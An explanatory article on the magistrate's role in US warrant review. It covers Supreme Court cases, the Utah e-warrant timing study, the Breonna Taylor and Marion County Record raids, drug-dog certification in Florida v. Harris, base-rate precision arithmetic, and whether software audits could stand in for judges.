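# The judge's role in issuing warrants, and whether an automated audit could replace it

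## How a warrant is issued and what could replace the judge

A warrant is a written order that permits the police to make a particular search, seizure or arrest. In many legal systems, officers must get one before they enter a home, read private messages or arrest a suspect, unless an exception such as an emergency applies. To apply, an officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts behind the suspicion. A magistrate, who may be a judge or another official, then decides whether to issue the warrant. This is called prior review because someone outside the investigation makes the decision before the police act.

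Some of the suspicion that officers bring to magistrates now comes from software. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, describes local, state and federal police agencies using AI, including cameras that read license plates and search tools that find a vehicle from a typed description. Engineers can test a program on thousands of cases with known answers, which is hard to do with a magistrate. Some people therefore ask whether testing and auditing could do the magistrate's job, and the answer depends a good deal on what that job is.

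### From the affidavit to the search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and sets conditions for warrants. A warrant requires "probable cause", and the officer must support the application "by Oath or affirmation". The warrant must also "particularly" describe the place the police may search and the people or things they may seize.

*United States v. Leon*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1984, began with a fairly ordinary warrant application. In August 1981 an informant of unproven reliability told police in Burbank, California, that a couple called Armando and Patsy were selling cocaine and methaqualone, a sedative, from their house. The informant had seen one sale, about five months earlier. Officers began watching and saw visitors leave with small packages. They traced one car to a man once arrested with 50 pounds of marijuana.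 His probation file led them to Alberto Leon, whom another informant had accused of storing drugs at home. They also noted that the couple took separate flights to Miami and came back together. Officer Cyril Rombach put all this into an affidavit and consulted three deputy district attorneys, the local prosecutors. In September a state judge signed a warrant for three homes and several cars.

A judge must find probable cause before signing a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the modern version of that standard in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). In May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing Lance and Sue Gates of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that Sue would drive to Florida on May 3 and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car home with drugs in the trunk. A detective found Lance's flight booking. Federal agents watched him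 land in West Palm Beach and go to a motel room registered to Susan Gates. The next morning they saw him head north with a woman in a car with Illinois plates. Based on the letter and the detective's affidavit, a judge issued a warrant for the couple's home and car. The police were waiting when the couple got back, and found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

The Illinois courts threw the evidence out under an older test, which required an affidavit to show separately how an informant knew the facts and why anyone should believe the informant. An anonymous letter will seldom pass that test. The Supreme Court abandoned it and told magistrates to use common sense to decide, from all the circumstances in the affidavit, whether there is "a fair probability" that the search will turn up contraband or evidence. Strength on one point can make up for weakness on another, as the confirmed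 travel plans did for the letter, even though it was wrong about Sue flying home. An affidavit is still insufficient if the officer swears only to having reliable information and believing that there is heroin in a house. This gives the magistrate almost nothing to judge, and the magistrate may not just ratify another person's conclusion.

The justices also declined to put a number on probable cause, saying that a numerically precise degree of certainty "may not be helpful". A tester can report that a tool is right 60 percent of the time, but has no figure from the Court to compare that with.

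Besides judging the strength of the suspicion, the magistrate has to decide where the police may search and what they may look for. The warrant must specify both, a requirement called particularity. The Burbank warrant covered three addresses, the suspects' cars and a long list of items connected with drug dealing. A general warrant, by contrast, leaves officers enough discretion for "general, exploratory rummaging", as the Congressional Research Service explains. A warrant can fail for lack of particularity no matter how strong the suspicion behind it is.

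Then the police carry out the search. A Colorado Judicial Branch rule gives officers in that state 14 days to do so and requires them to leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt for whatever they take. An occupant can see from the copy that the officers have authority and how far it extends, a benefit the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned in *Gates*. *Rule 41* of the federal rules of criminal procedure requires federal officers to write the exact date and time of the search on the warrant. The standard federal form, the U.S. Courts' *Search and Seizure Warrant* (2013), directs them to draw up an inventory and promptly return it, with the warrant, to a magistrate judge. Lawyers call this step the return. It gives the court a dated record of the search and of what the police took, which an auditor would also want.

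### The later challenge in court

In the Burbank searches, police found large quantities of drugs at two of the addresses and a small quantity at the third. Federal prosecutors brought charges, and the defendants asked the trial court to suppress the evidence under the exclusionary rule, which lets US courts keep illegally obtained evidence out of a trial. A court usually reviews a warrant a second time only when someone is prosecuted and objects.

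The trial judge thought the case was close but found no probable cause. Nobody had established that the informant was reliable, the one reported sale was nearly too old to count, and the rest was as consistent with innocence as with guilt. A divided appeals court agreed. But the trial judge suppressed only part of the evidence, because defendants can object only to searches of places where they themselves have a recognized privacy interest. None of the four defendants had such an interest in the condominium where police had found much of what they seized.

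Several judges had read the same affidavit and reached different answers. Finding drugs did not settle the matter, because the question was what the affidavit had shown before the search. This complicates an audit, because the Burbank warrant counts as a success if the auditor scores warrants by whether the police found drugs, but as a mistake if the auditor scores them by what later courts decided.

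The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the warrant lacked probable cause but voted six to three to admit the evidence anyway. Justice Byron White's majority opinion treats the exclusionary rule as a way to deter police misconduct. An officer who reasonably relies on a judge's warrant has usually committed no misconduct, so there is nothing to deter. White weighed this against the harm of losing good evidence. One study he cited estimated that prosecutors lost between 0.6 and 2.35 percent of felony arrests because of the rule, and White replied to those who considered this share small that it still represented a large number of people. The ruling created the good-faith exception, under which courts admit evidence when officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later proved defective.

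White attached four limits. Courts will still suppress the evidence if the officer misled the magistrate with statements the officer knew were false or made with reckless disregard for the truth, or if the magistrate wholly abandoned the judicial role. They will also suppress it if the affidavit was so thin that no reasonable officer could have believed it showed probable cause, or if the warrant was so vague about the place to search or the things to look for that officers could not reasonably presume it valid.

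*Leon* made the magistrate's decision more important, because a mistake about probable cause often has no effect on the trial once a warrant has been issued. For many searches, prior review is therefore the only point at which weak grounds can stop anything. The Court was not convinced that magistrates who act as rubber stamps were a major problem, and it thought closer supervision or removal was a better remedy for them than excluding the evidence. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), a study of electronic applications in Utah, gives reason to question that view. It found that over 98 percent of warrants were eventually approved and that the median review took three minutes.

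False statements are a separate difficulty, because the magistrate hears only from the officer. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) lets defendants challenge them afterwards. Two detectives in Dover, Delaware, had sworn that they spoke personally with two men at Jerome Franks's workplace about the clothes he usually wore. Franks's lawyer wanted to call the men to testify that no such interviews had happened, but the state courts refused to hear them. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is entitled to a hearing after a substantial preliminary showing that the officer lied or was reckless about the truth. The defendant needs something like sworn statements from witnesses, or a good explanation for not having them; wanting to cross-examine the officer is not enough. The false passages must also have been necessary to establish probable cause. If what remains without them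 would fall short, and the defendant proves the falsehood at the hearing, the warrant is void. This procedure requires an officer who swore to the facts and whose state of mind a court can examine.

### Why the police may not decide for themselves

In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction because officers had searched a hotel room without a warrant, even though they were right that it contained opium. A Seattle detective and four federal agents, all experienced in narcotics work, smelled burning opium in the hotel and followed the smell to Room 1. They knocked, went in, arrested the woman inside and found opium and smoking equipment that was still warm. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for a majority of five, said that a magistrate might have found the smell highly persuasive evidence. Officers may reason from evidence like anyone else, but the inference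 that justifies a search should come from "a neutral and detached magistrate" and not from someone "engaged in the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". No suspect was fleeing and nobody was about to destroy the evidence, so the only reasons for skipping the warrant were inconvenience and a slight delay.

Whether something else could replace the magistrate depends partly on how we read Jackson. He may have been making a point about bias, that officers caught up in a chase misjudge evidence more often than outsiders do, even though these particular officers did not. If that was his only point, a sufficiently accurate and disinterested substitute might do as well as a magistrate. But Jackson also wrote about power, and he ended by contrasting a government whose officers are under the law with a police state in which they *are* the law. Test results can't resolve that concern,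 because it would remain even if the police were always right.

*Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971) counts against the first reading. After a 14-year-old girl was murdered in 1964, New Hampshire's attorney general took personal charge of the investigation. Acting as a justice of the peace, the attorney general then signed the warrant to search the suspect's car, and later led the prosecution. The state defended the warrant partly by arguing that any magistrate would have issued it on the same evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true. It reasoned that a well-founded belief that a search would find evidence does not make up for the lack of a proper decision-maker, and it thought investigators could not be neutral about their own investigations. The trial record also showed that such warrants were routine rather than an emergency measure. The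 local police chief testified that the department normally had a fellow officer sign its warrants, and named three captains who were justices of the peace.

Independence can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the police. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), the justice of the peace who authorized a search earned $5 for each search warrant issued and nothing for a refusal. The justice had no salary and had issued about 10,000 arrest and search warrants since January 1973. Asked whether the fee came to mind when considering an application, the justice said it had, adding, "It's only human nature." Georgia's highest court had thought the sum too small to matter. The Supreme Court held that the financial incentive alone made the arrangement unconstitutional, without asking whether this warrant or any of the others had been a mistake.

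An official can be independent without being a judge, though. *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972) concerned an arrest warrant for impaired driving issued by a municipal court clerk in Florida. The clerks were civil servants who collected traffic fines and prepared the court's records, and they needed no legal training. They could issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances but not for state crimes, and they could not issue search warrants. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the system. It held that the person who issues a warrant must be neutral and detached, and must be capable of deciding whether probable cause exists.

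The clerks met the detachment requirement because they worked under the municipal judge and had no ties to police or prosecutors. The Court also found them capable, reasoning that jurors without legal training decide harder questions every day. It suggested that a judge with a crowded docket might treat applications more hastily than a clerk would. The Court presumed the clerks' competence from the nature of the job and had no evidence of how often they were right. It also left open whether a state could give the power to issue warrants to someone entirely outside the judicial branch, which is one reason it is uncertain how the test would apply to software.

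### Three ways to replace the judge with an audit

Some proposals would keep the judge and add an audit to the existing process. The others would remove part of that process, but they differ on which part.

Detector certification means testing a tool, such as a trained dog or a program that matches files, in advance and then accepting its alerts without a fresh judgement in each case. Testers try the tool on items whose contents they already know. Its false-positive rate (the share of innocent people or items it wrongly flags) and its precision (the share of its alerts that are correct) both matter and are easy to confuse.

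Suppose a detector screens 10,000 parcels, of which 100 contain drugs. It flags 95 of those 100, and it has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so it also flags 99 of the 9,900 clean parcels. That makes 194 alerts, 95 of them correct, for a precision of 49 percent. Now suppose only 10 of the 10,000 parcels contain drugs. The same detector, with the same false-positive rate, flags nine or ten of them and about 100 clean ones, and precision drops to about 9 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of items that contain drugs, *s* the share of those that the detector flags and *f* the false-positive rate, then

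precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A magistrate who learns of an alert wants to know how likely it is that the parcel contains drugs. Precision, unlike the false-positive rate, measures this directly. A laboratory test can establish only *s* and *f*. The value of *p* depends on where the police use the detector, so a certificate from one setting may mislead in another. Certification removes the magistrate's own judgment about whether the alert amounts to probable cause. Officers might still have to apply for a warrant, and a magistrate might still decide how far the search may go, but the testers would already have decided how much weight the alert deserves.

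An automated reviewer is software that reads the whole application and approves or refuses it, while auditors check its decisions. It replaces only the human decision on the application. The officer still swears to an affidavit, the order still names a place, and a defendant can still go to court later. Auditors could measure how often the software agrees with experienced judges on the same applications, whether it treats near-identical applications alike, and how often the searches it allows find what the police were looking for. The Burbank case suggests that these measures will sometimes conflict. Refusals are even harder to score, because normally no search follows and nobody learns what the police would have found.

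Of the possible replacements, after-the-fact audit departs furthest from the current process. Officers search on their own judgement and record what they did, and people or software later check the records against the rules. This removes the application, the decision and any limits that a magistrate would have written in advance. But an audit could measure things that a magistrate reviewing a single affidavit cannot see: the share of all searches that broke the rules, how often searches found nothing, and whether one unit's record is much worse than another's. It could also cover searches of people who are never charged and so never get a suppression hearing. However, it comes too late to protect the person searched. As the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Leon* about the exclusionary rule, the wrong is complete once the unlawful search takes place, and a later remedy cannot undo the invasion.

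### What a judge may contribute besides accuracy

All of these measurements concern whether a search was justified or followed the rules. A judge who reviews an application may also:

- limit the search to named places and things;
- make the officer give reasons that another person can examine;
- bind the officer to a statement under oath;
- decide before anyone knows what the search will find;
- keep the executive branch, which includes the police, from approving its own searches.

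## How Utah judges review electronic warrant applications

Most of these contributions depend on the judge reading the application. Utah has unusually good evidence on whether judges do, because its electronic warrant system records, to the second, when a judge opens and decides an application.

### Warrants by text message

Utah launched its e-Warrants system in 2008. A year earlier, the state's supreme court had excused police for collecting blood-alcohol evidence without a warrant, because the alcohol could disappear before officers could get one in person. By 2018, more than forty states used electronic warrants in some form.

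An officer chooses a template and fills in the place, the items sought, the facts and a summary of the officer's experience. The system then alerts the judge on call. James Blanch, a judge in the district that includes Salt Lake City, described the job in The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*. During a week on call, Blanch changes his ringtone to something like an air-raid siren so he won't miss requests at night. He clicks a green thumbs-up to approve an application or a red thumbs-down to refuse it, and can send the officer comments on what is wrong.

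Officers used to travel to a courthouse and answer a judge's questions face to face. *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights* (Pearl, 2025) argues that the inconvenience was useful because officers would not make the trip without good evidence. Now an officer can submit a weak application with very little effort, and the judge may never speak to the person who swore to it.

Journalists and campaigners looked at Utah's records before academics did. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Getting a warrant should be harder than it is* (2018) reported that judges had approved only about two dozen of 8,400 electronic warrants in under a minute, and more than half in under ten. Those times ran from when the officer submitted the application, so they included any wait before the judge opened it, which an audit of review times would have to take into account. The Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning think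 tank in Utah, then obtained a year of records that also showed when the judge opened the file. Judges approved 13 percent of those warrants less than a minute after opening the file, and over half in less than three minutes.

### What the researchers could and could not see

*Unwarranted Warrants?*, by the law professors Miguel de Figueiredo and Dane Thorley and the linguist Brett Hashimoto, covers 33,465 applications. More than 3,200 officers sent them to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The time stamps came from the Utah Department of Public Safety, which refused to release them until the researchers appealed. The team saved the texts by hand from the state courts' online records because the courts forbid automated downloading.

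The team then used software to turn the page images into text, count the words and extract names, dates and criminal statutes, according to the appendix to *Unwarranted Warrants?*. They used BERT, an early language model, to find the passage in each affidavit that set out the facts, so that they could ignore standard wording. They also compared every approved affidavit with every other one, about 900 million comparisons, and scored each pair from 0 to 1 by how much of the wording matched.

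The agencies do not keep affidavits that a judge refused or an officer withdrew. The researchers therefore know how long judges spent on those applications but not what was in them. They had to use the on-call rota to infer which judge had refused an application, and in two of the state's eight judicial districts they couldn't. Sealed warrants and the few that officers still file on paper are also missing from the data.

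The recorded time is mostly an upper limit on review time, since it includes preparing the warrant and any interruption while the file was open. It could also be too low in some cases, because some judges said the software had kicked them out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the clock. The researchers found no sign of such restarts but concede that their copy of the data would probably not show them.

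The most important gap is that nobody knows how many of the applications deserved approval.

### How long judges took

Judges took a median of three minutes overall, with a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds for approvals and 6 minutes 54 seconds for refusals. A tenth of approvals took 57 seconds or less. Of the applications they decided, judges approved 93 percent on first submission and 98 percent after resubmissions. Máximo Langer, reviewing the study in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, points out that these percentages exclude applications that officers withdrew. Including them lowers the figures to 90 and 97 percent.

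The typical approval takes about three minutes, which does not prove that judges skipped anything. The median approved affidavit has 979 words, so a judge would have to read about 345 words a minute to finish it in the typical time. Adults read nonfiction at about 238 words a minute on average, and a judge who has seen hundreds of similar forms is probably faster. The factual passage has a median of 465 words, which an average adult could read in about two minutes.

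The researchers put more weight on how little an affidavit's length seems to affect review time. The correlation between word count and review time is 0.069, or 0.066 for the factual passages alone, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo takes this as a sign that judges are "only doing a perfunctory reading".

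The coefficient probably can't support that conclusion. Even after the researchers removed reviews of more than 60 hours, the longest remaining approval had lasted about 43 hours, presumably because someone left a file open, and a few extreme values can hide a relationship that holds for most cases. When the researchers controlled for the judge's background, the type of warrant, the district and the time, every 600 additional words was associated with about one more minute of review. The medians for different crimes show the same pattern. Motor vehicle affidavits, mostly about drunk driving, had a median length of 659 words and a median approval time of 1:58, while those about vice and morals offenses had medians of 1,416 words and 3:49. Dividing median length by median time gives between about 335 and 410 words a minute for each of the study's six crime categories. Judges seem to spend longer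 on longer affidavits, but at a pace that leaves little time to think about them.

The fastest reviews are harder to defend. Judges approved 1,863 warrants in a minute or less, not counting drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. The affidavits for these warrants were about as long as the others. Their factual passages had a median of 438 words, and the median review took 43 seconds. That is roughly 600 words a minute, which is closer to scanning for keywords than to reading. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a nighttime no-knock search, in which officers may enter without announcing themselves. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument.

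Review times and approval rates vary widely with the judge on call. About half the judges had a median review time of three minutes or less, including twenty at two minutes or less and a few at around one minute. In one district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the quickest. Some judges approved almost every application, while others approved less than 80 percent. Assignment isn't random, so part of this variation may come from differences in the applications.

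### Judges' backgrounds and the errors they missed

Some of the links with judges' careers surprised the researchers. Reviews were about 13 seconds shorter for each additional year a judge had served. Former criminal defense lawyers were more than two minutes faster, on average, than judges without that experience. The researchers had expected former prosecutors to be lenient, but they were less likely to approve applications, with odds about 0.7 times those of other judges. If other judges approved 94 of every 100 applications, former prosecutors would approve about 92. Women and judges with law degrees were also less likely to approve applications. White judges were more likely to, although the evidence for that was weaker.

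This does not show that a career in defense work makes a judge hasty. Only 19 of the judges had done such work. The researchers suggest that these judges may know where warrants usually go wrong, or that Utah's conservative governors and senators may choose defense lawyers who are unusually sympathetic to the police.

The team also read 231 randomly chosen approvals in full, and then 40 of those that had taken a minute or less. Several had very weak grounds. One warrant let officers take DNA from two people after police found a stolen gun in their car, but the affidavit gave no reason for collecting the DNA. Another, in a child pornography case, covered everyone living at an address although the evidence pointed to a single internet subscriber. A third, approved in 39 seconds, let police seize a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. It gave no owner or address,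 so on its face it covered any phone of that description.

These examples show that judges sometimes approve bad applications, but not how often. The researchers published no error rate. When they read the applications that were approved fastest, they knew how fast the approvals had been, and they had no refused applications for comparison.

### Whether judges are a rubber stamp

De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley found that Utah judges refused about 6 percent of first submissions and spent more than twice as long on refusals as on approvals, which suggests that judges slow down when something looks wrong. The researchers don't go as far as critics, including defense lawyers, who have worried for years that judges simply approve whatever the police send, but they do think that judges miss subtler problems. Members of the Utah judiciary dispute the study's conclusions, KSL NewsRadio (2026)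 reported in April.

Utah officials had already offered some explanations for the fast approvals when the Libertas records came out. A judge who has refused an application only needs to check the correction when it is resubmitted, and an officer running a large investigation may submit the same facts in several affidavits. Both explanations are plausible, but the study gives them limited support. Counting only first submissions raised the median approval time by three seconds. Leaving out drunk-driving warrants added 21 seconds. Removing every affidavit that closely resembled another lowered the median from 2:50 to 2:38.

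The similarity test is weaker than it looks. If a judge reads the first affidavit in a batch carefully and then skims five copies, the researchers' method excludes all six. Comparing the first affidavit in each batch with the later ones would be better, and the existing data should allow this.

Prosecutors may also have caught the bad applications before a judge saw them. In Utah a prosecutor or a police supervisor screens some requests, but the rules do not require it. Judges were not reliably faster or slower to approve affidavits that mentioned a lawyer's review. Screening could still explain part of the high approval rate. If it does, police and prosecutors do much of the filtering, and the Supreme Court in *Coolidge* thought they could not be neutral about their own investigations.

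The hardest explanation to test is that officers hold back weak requests because they know a judge will read them. If officers had learned not to send bad applications to a strict judge, that judge would approve nearly everything, just as a careless judge would. Several Utah officers told the researchers that they knew which judges to avoid and often held an application until a more favorable judge came on duty. This suggests that expecting review affects what officers do, but also that they can avoid stricter judges by waiting.

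Pearl believes that electronic filing has weakened the deterrent, and compares the 98 percent approval rate for electronic applications with 92 percent for traditional ones, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Reviews were already quick long before electronic systems. In a study published in 1985, Richard Van Duizend and colleagues watched 84 warrant proceedings, and the median lasted 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

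Better records could help distinguish between some of these explanations. Courts could keep refused and withdrawn affidavits, and prosecutors could log the requests they stop. A panel that included defense lawyers could reread a random sample of applications without knowing the judge's decision or how long it took. If the panel rejected far more of the one-minute approvals than of the slower ones, haste would be the likely cause of the difference.

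Measuring deterrence would take something closer to an experiment. A court could announce that a second judge will read every application in certain randomly chosen weeks, and see whether officers send fewer or better applications in those weeks. If the second judge read them only after the first had ruled, the experiment would also show how much the prospect of an audit deters weak applications.

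### What federal magistrates said about their own scrutiny

When the Supreme Court created the good-faith exception in *Leon*, the justices disagreed about how it would affect magistrates. Defendants would have less reason to challenge a warrant, so magistrates would have less reason to fear reversal. Justice White thought magistrates might become more careful. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, expected them to give less attention to reviewing warrants, which would become an "inconsequential chore".

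Gulati, Knight and Levi (2013), in *In the Absence of Scrutiny*, tried to find out who was right. They planned to compare search returns from before and after 1984, since searches should have started to find less if magistrates had become careless. They coded more than 800 warrants and found that over 90 percent of searches had turned up something, but the forms were too vague to show whether a search had succeeded. In arson cases, for example, officers asked for soil samples, which they were bound to find.

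So the three relied on interviews with about thirty judges in two southern states, 27 of whom had served as federal magistrate judges. Almost none could think of any effect *Leon* had. They said they read warrant applications themselves, although some had law clerks draft opinions. They also required a federal prosecutor to approve each application first. They insisted that they did not defer to the prosecutor, but said that federal applications nearly always met the standard easily. Gulati and colleagues found no sign that scrutiny had risen or fallen. They found a good deal of ritual, and wondered whether it reflected the judges' sense that a search is a serious use of power even when the decision is easy.

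Interviews can establish only what judges say they do. Blanch told the *Tribune* that he usually spent five to ten minutes on a warrant, well above the typical time in the state's records. The Utah researchers did not show judges their own review times, but found that judges were shocked to hear that any review took less than a minute. The researchers suspect that nearly all of the judges overestimate the time they spend.

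Most of the federal judges interviewed paid no attention to what the searches they authorized found. They saw probable cause as a legal question of whether the affidavit met the standard set by earlier cases, not as a prediction they could check against the results. Only one said he might think differently of a prosecutor whose searches kept finding very little. An auditor who scored these judges by how often searches succeed would be measuring something most of them do not believe they are estimating.

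### Breonna Taylor and the *Marion County Record*

In March 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke down Breonna Taylor's door and shot her dead. She was not a suspect in the investigation that led to the search. A judge had signed five no-knock warrants within twelve minutes, including the one for her home. That is about two and a half minutes each, close to the normal pace in Utah.

The application had two faults. It relied on a claim that a postal inspector had reported Taylor receiving packages from a drug dealer. According to the Institute for Justice's *New Case Challenges Unreliable Warrants*, the judge never questioned the inspector, who later denied saying this. The affidavit also gave little or no reason to think that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or would destroy evidence, though a no-knock warrant requires such reasons. A careful reader could have noticed that the reasons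 were missing, but someone would have had to call the inspector to discover that the first claim was false.

In 2023, police raided the *Marion County Record*, a small newspaper in Kansas, after its journalists legally obtained a local business owner's driving records. The police chief, Gideon Cody, treated this as a computer crime and obtained warrants to search the newsroom and the home of the paper's co-owners. One of them, 98-year-old Joan Meyer, died within two days of the raid. The county attorney said he had printed the warrant applications without reading them.

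Techdirt's *Looks Like The Judge Who OK’ed A Raid On A Small Town* (2024) quotes magistrate Laura Viar's explanation to a state disciplinary panel, which took no action against her. Viar said she had begun looking over the papers when the police chief swore that the facts were true, and she then signed the applications. Techdirt concludes that she signed before reading them properly. Her signature at that point may have recorded only the oath, so the passage does not show how closely she read the applications before issuing the warrants. Claims in federal lawsuits also conflict with her account that the chief swore to the facts before she signed.

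Cody did all this in person and on paper. Electronic records would have shown when she signed and how long she had the papers, but not why she thought searching a newsroom was lawful.

### Auditing the judge

The Utah study is a largely automated audit of judges. Software measured more than 33,000 decisions, and people read 271 of the files. Any state with similar records could repeat the audit every month to see which judges routinely decide in under a minute, whether their approval rates are far from their colleagues', and whether officers time their applications to reach particular judges. A simple check for empty fields might have caught the iPhone warrant before the judge signed it.

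De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley recommend audits to improve judicial review. Another judge could review a random hour of a colleague's decisions as they happen, or a group including prosecutors, police and defense lawyers could review past ones. Judges could also see their own review times and learn what the searches they approved found. The researchers suggest limits on no-knock entry, compulsory screening by prosecutors or police chiefs in high-stakes cases, more money for the courts, and panels of magistrates for the most intrusive or technical warrants. They advise against a minimum review time, since a judge can leave a file open without reading it. They doubt that a fixed scoring formula would work well and warn that it could worsen racial and class disparities.

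Libertas and the state's defense lawyers proposed making judges write down why they approved each warrant. The courts replied that there was no evidence of judges violating anyone's rights, as The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported. But such evidence is hard to find when the only record of an approval is a time stamp and a signature. Written reasons would let an auditor check whether the judge had noticed a weak point in an affidavit, though judges might use standard phrases, which software could now write for them.

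Routine audits would be most valuable for searches that never reach a courtroom. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, defendants got physical evidence suppressed in only 0.69 percent. Steve Burton, who led Utah's association of criminal defense lawyers, was more worried about people whose homes police search without finding anything. An audit could include those searches, but only if officers filed clear returns.

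But an audit that only compares affidavits with one another and checks timing will miss a well-written lie. The claim about the postal inspector was sworn and specific, and the affidavit alone would have given software no more reason to flag it than it gave the judge. To find the lie, auditors would have to check the affidavit against the police file and with the people it cites. Reviewers later made a similar check of intelligence wiretap applications, using the files behind them.

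## Drug dogs and file matching, where courts rely on a detector's tested accuracy

In the Utah applications, an officer gave grounds for suspicion and a judge decided whether they were sufficient. When the grounds come from a trained dog or a matching program, a court can also ask how well the detector did in tests. The leading US case on detector certification concerns a German shepherd called Aldo.

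### *Florida v. Harris*

In June 2006, Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck in Liberty County, Florida, because its license plate had expired. Harris was shaking, had an open can of beer and refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley then walked his drug dog, Aldo, around the truck, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle, signaling that he smelled drugs. Wheetley searched the truck and found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the five drugs Aldo was trained to detect. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped the truck again. Aldo alerted at the same door, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

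No magistrate approved either search, because police in the US can search a car without a warrant if they have probable cause. A judge considered Aldo's reliability only when Harris asked the trial court to suppress the evidence. The second search came up in court only because the first had led to charges.

Florida's highest court ruled for Harris, holding that a dog's training and certification could not establish probable cause by themselves. The state also had to explain what the certificate meant, show the handler's experience and produce records of the dog's work in the field, including alerts after which officers found nothing. Such records might reveal that a handler cues the dog, knowingly or not, or that the dog responds to the smell of drugs that are no longer there. Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests, so under this ruling Aldo's alert could never have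 justified a search.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, rejected the list of required evidence because, as the Court said in *Gates*, strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. She also questioned how a newly trained dog could meet the requirements.

She also thought field records were worse evidence than controlled tests. If a dog misses a car full of drugs, the officer doesn't search it and nobody learns of the mistake. If a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may have been too well hidden, or the dog may have smelled a residue. In a controlled test, the designers know where the drugs are. So if a "bona fide organization" has certified a dog after such a test, a court may presume that its alert gives probable cause, unless other evidence conflicts with that.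 A court may presume the same for an uncertified dog that has recently and successfully completed a training program.

A defendant can still challenge the dog evidence before a judge. The defense may cross-examine the handler, call its own experts, argue that the testing standards were lax, and ask how the dog or handler did in the tests. It may also bring up the dog's record in the field or argue that something went wrong with this particular alert, for instance that the officer cued the dog or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. Harris's lawyer had not disputed the training at trial, so the Supreme Court refused to consider a later complaint that too little of the testing was blind, meaning that the handler did not know where the drugs were.

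Kagan's criticism of field records is sound if the question is whether the dog made a mistake, but the driver's concern is whether the search will find drugs. Even if Aldo correctly smelled methamphetamine that Harris's hand had left on the door, the search of the truck could still be fruitless. Kagan replied that the mere chance that the drugs are gone does not usually matter, though only field records could show how large that chance is.

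Aldo's one-year certificate, from a private company called Drug Beat, dated from 2004 and had expired. Wheetley and Aldo began working together only in 2005. The Court relied on their later training, which consisted of a 40-hour course and four hours of exercises each week. In the exercises, Wheetley hid drugs in some vehicles or buildings and left others empty. If he also handled Aldo, he knew where the dog should alert.

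Kagan also trusted police to want accurate dogs, since false alerts waste officers' time and expose them to risk. That is plausible for a department choosing its dogs, but an officer whose request to search has just been refused benefits from even a false alert, because it permits the search.

### The same detector on two roads

As with the parcels described earlier, the precision of a car detector depends on where police use it. Suppose it catches 99 percent of cars carrying drugs and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. On a road where 1 car in 100 carries drugs, 10,000 cars produce 99 true alerts and 99 false ones, a precision of 50 percent. On a road where 1 car in 1,000 carries drugs, precision is about 9 percent.

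Many judges would probably call the first figure a fair probability but not the second, even though the audit result is the same on both roads. The presumption in *Harris* is also the same for both, but a defendant could try to raise the difference between the roads as part of the surrounding circumstances.

Odds make the calculation easier to extend. If *s* is again the share of drug-carrying cars that the detector flags and *f* its false-positive rate, then

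odds after an alert = odds before the alert × (*s* / *f*).

Here *s*/*f* is 99, so an alert raises the odds of drugs from 1:99 to 1:1 on the first road, and from 1:999 to about 1:10 on the second. Suppose an officer on the first road sees a driver shaking and breathing rapidly, and one in ten such drivers carries drugs. The alert then raises the odds from 1:9 to 11:1, a probability of about 92 percent.

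So the officer's other observations can matter as much as the certificate. A judge who weighs all the circumstances, as *Gates* requires, considers information that the tester never had. But the multiplication works only if the detector's error rates are the same for nervous drivers as they were in the test, and there is evidence that for dogs they may not be.

### The handler's expectations

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer tested this in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011) with 18 handlers and their drug or explosives dogs. Law enforcement agencies had certified the dogs, according to Scientific American's *Handlers' Beliefs Can Influence Bomb Dog Alerts*. The teams searched four church rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. The researchers left one room alone and taped a sheet of red paper to the wall of another. In the third, they hid a decoy to interest the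 dog, such as sausage or a tennis ball. In the fourth, they hid a decoy and marked its location with red paper. They falsely told the handlers that a room might contain up to three target scents and that red paper sometimes marked a scent's location.

Each team did the four searches twice, for 144 searches in all. Handlers reported 225 alerts, about 1.6 per search, and all were wrong because there was nothing to find. The average number of alerts did not differ reliably between the rooms, but in the marked rooms handlers reported more alerts at the red paper than elsewhere. According to a passage from the study on Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*, the paper also drew more alerts than the hidden sausage and tennis balls did. The handlers' beliefs influenced where they reported alerts more than the dogs' interest in the decoys did.

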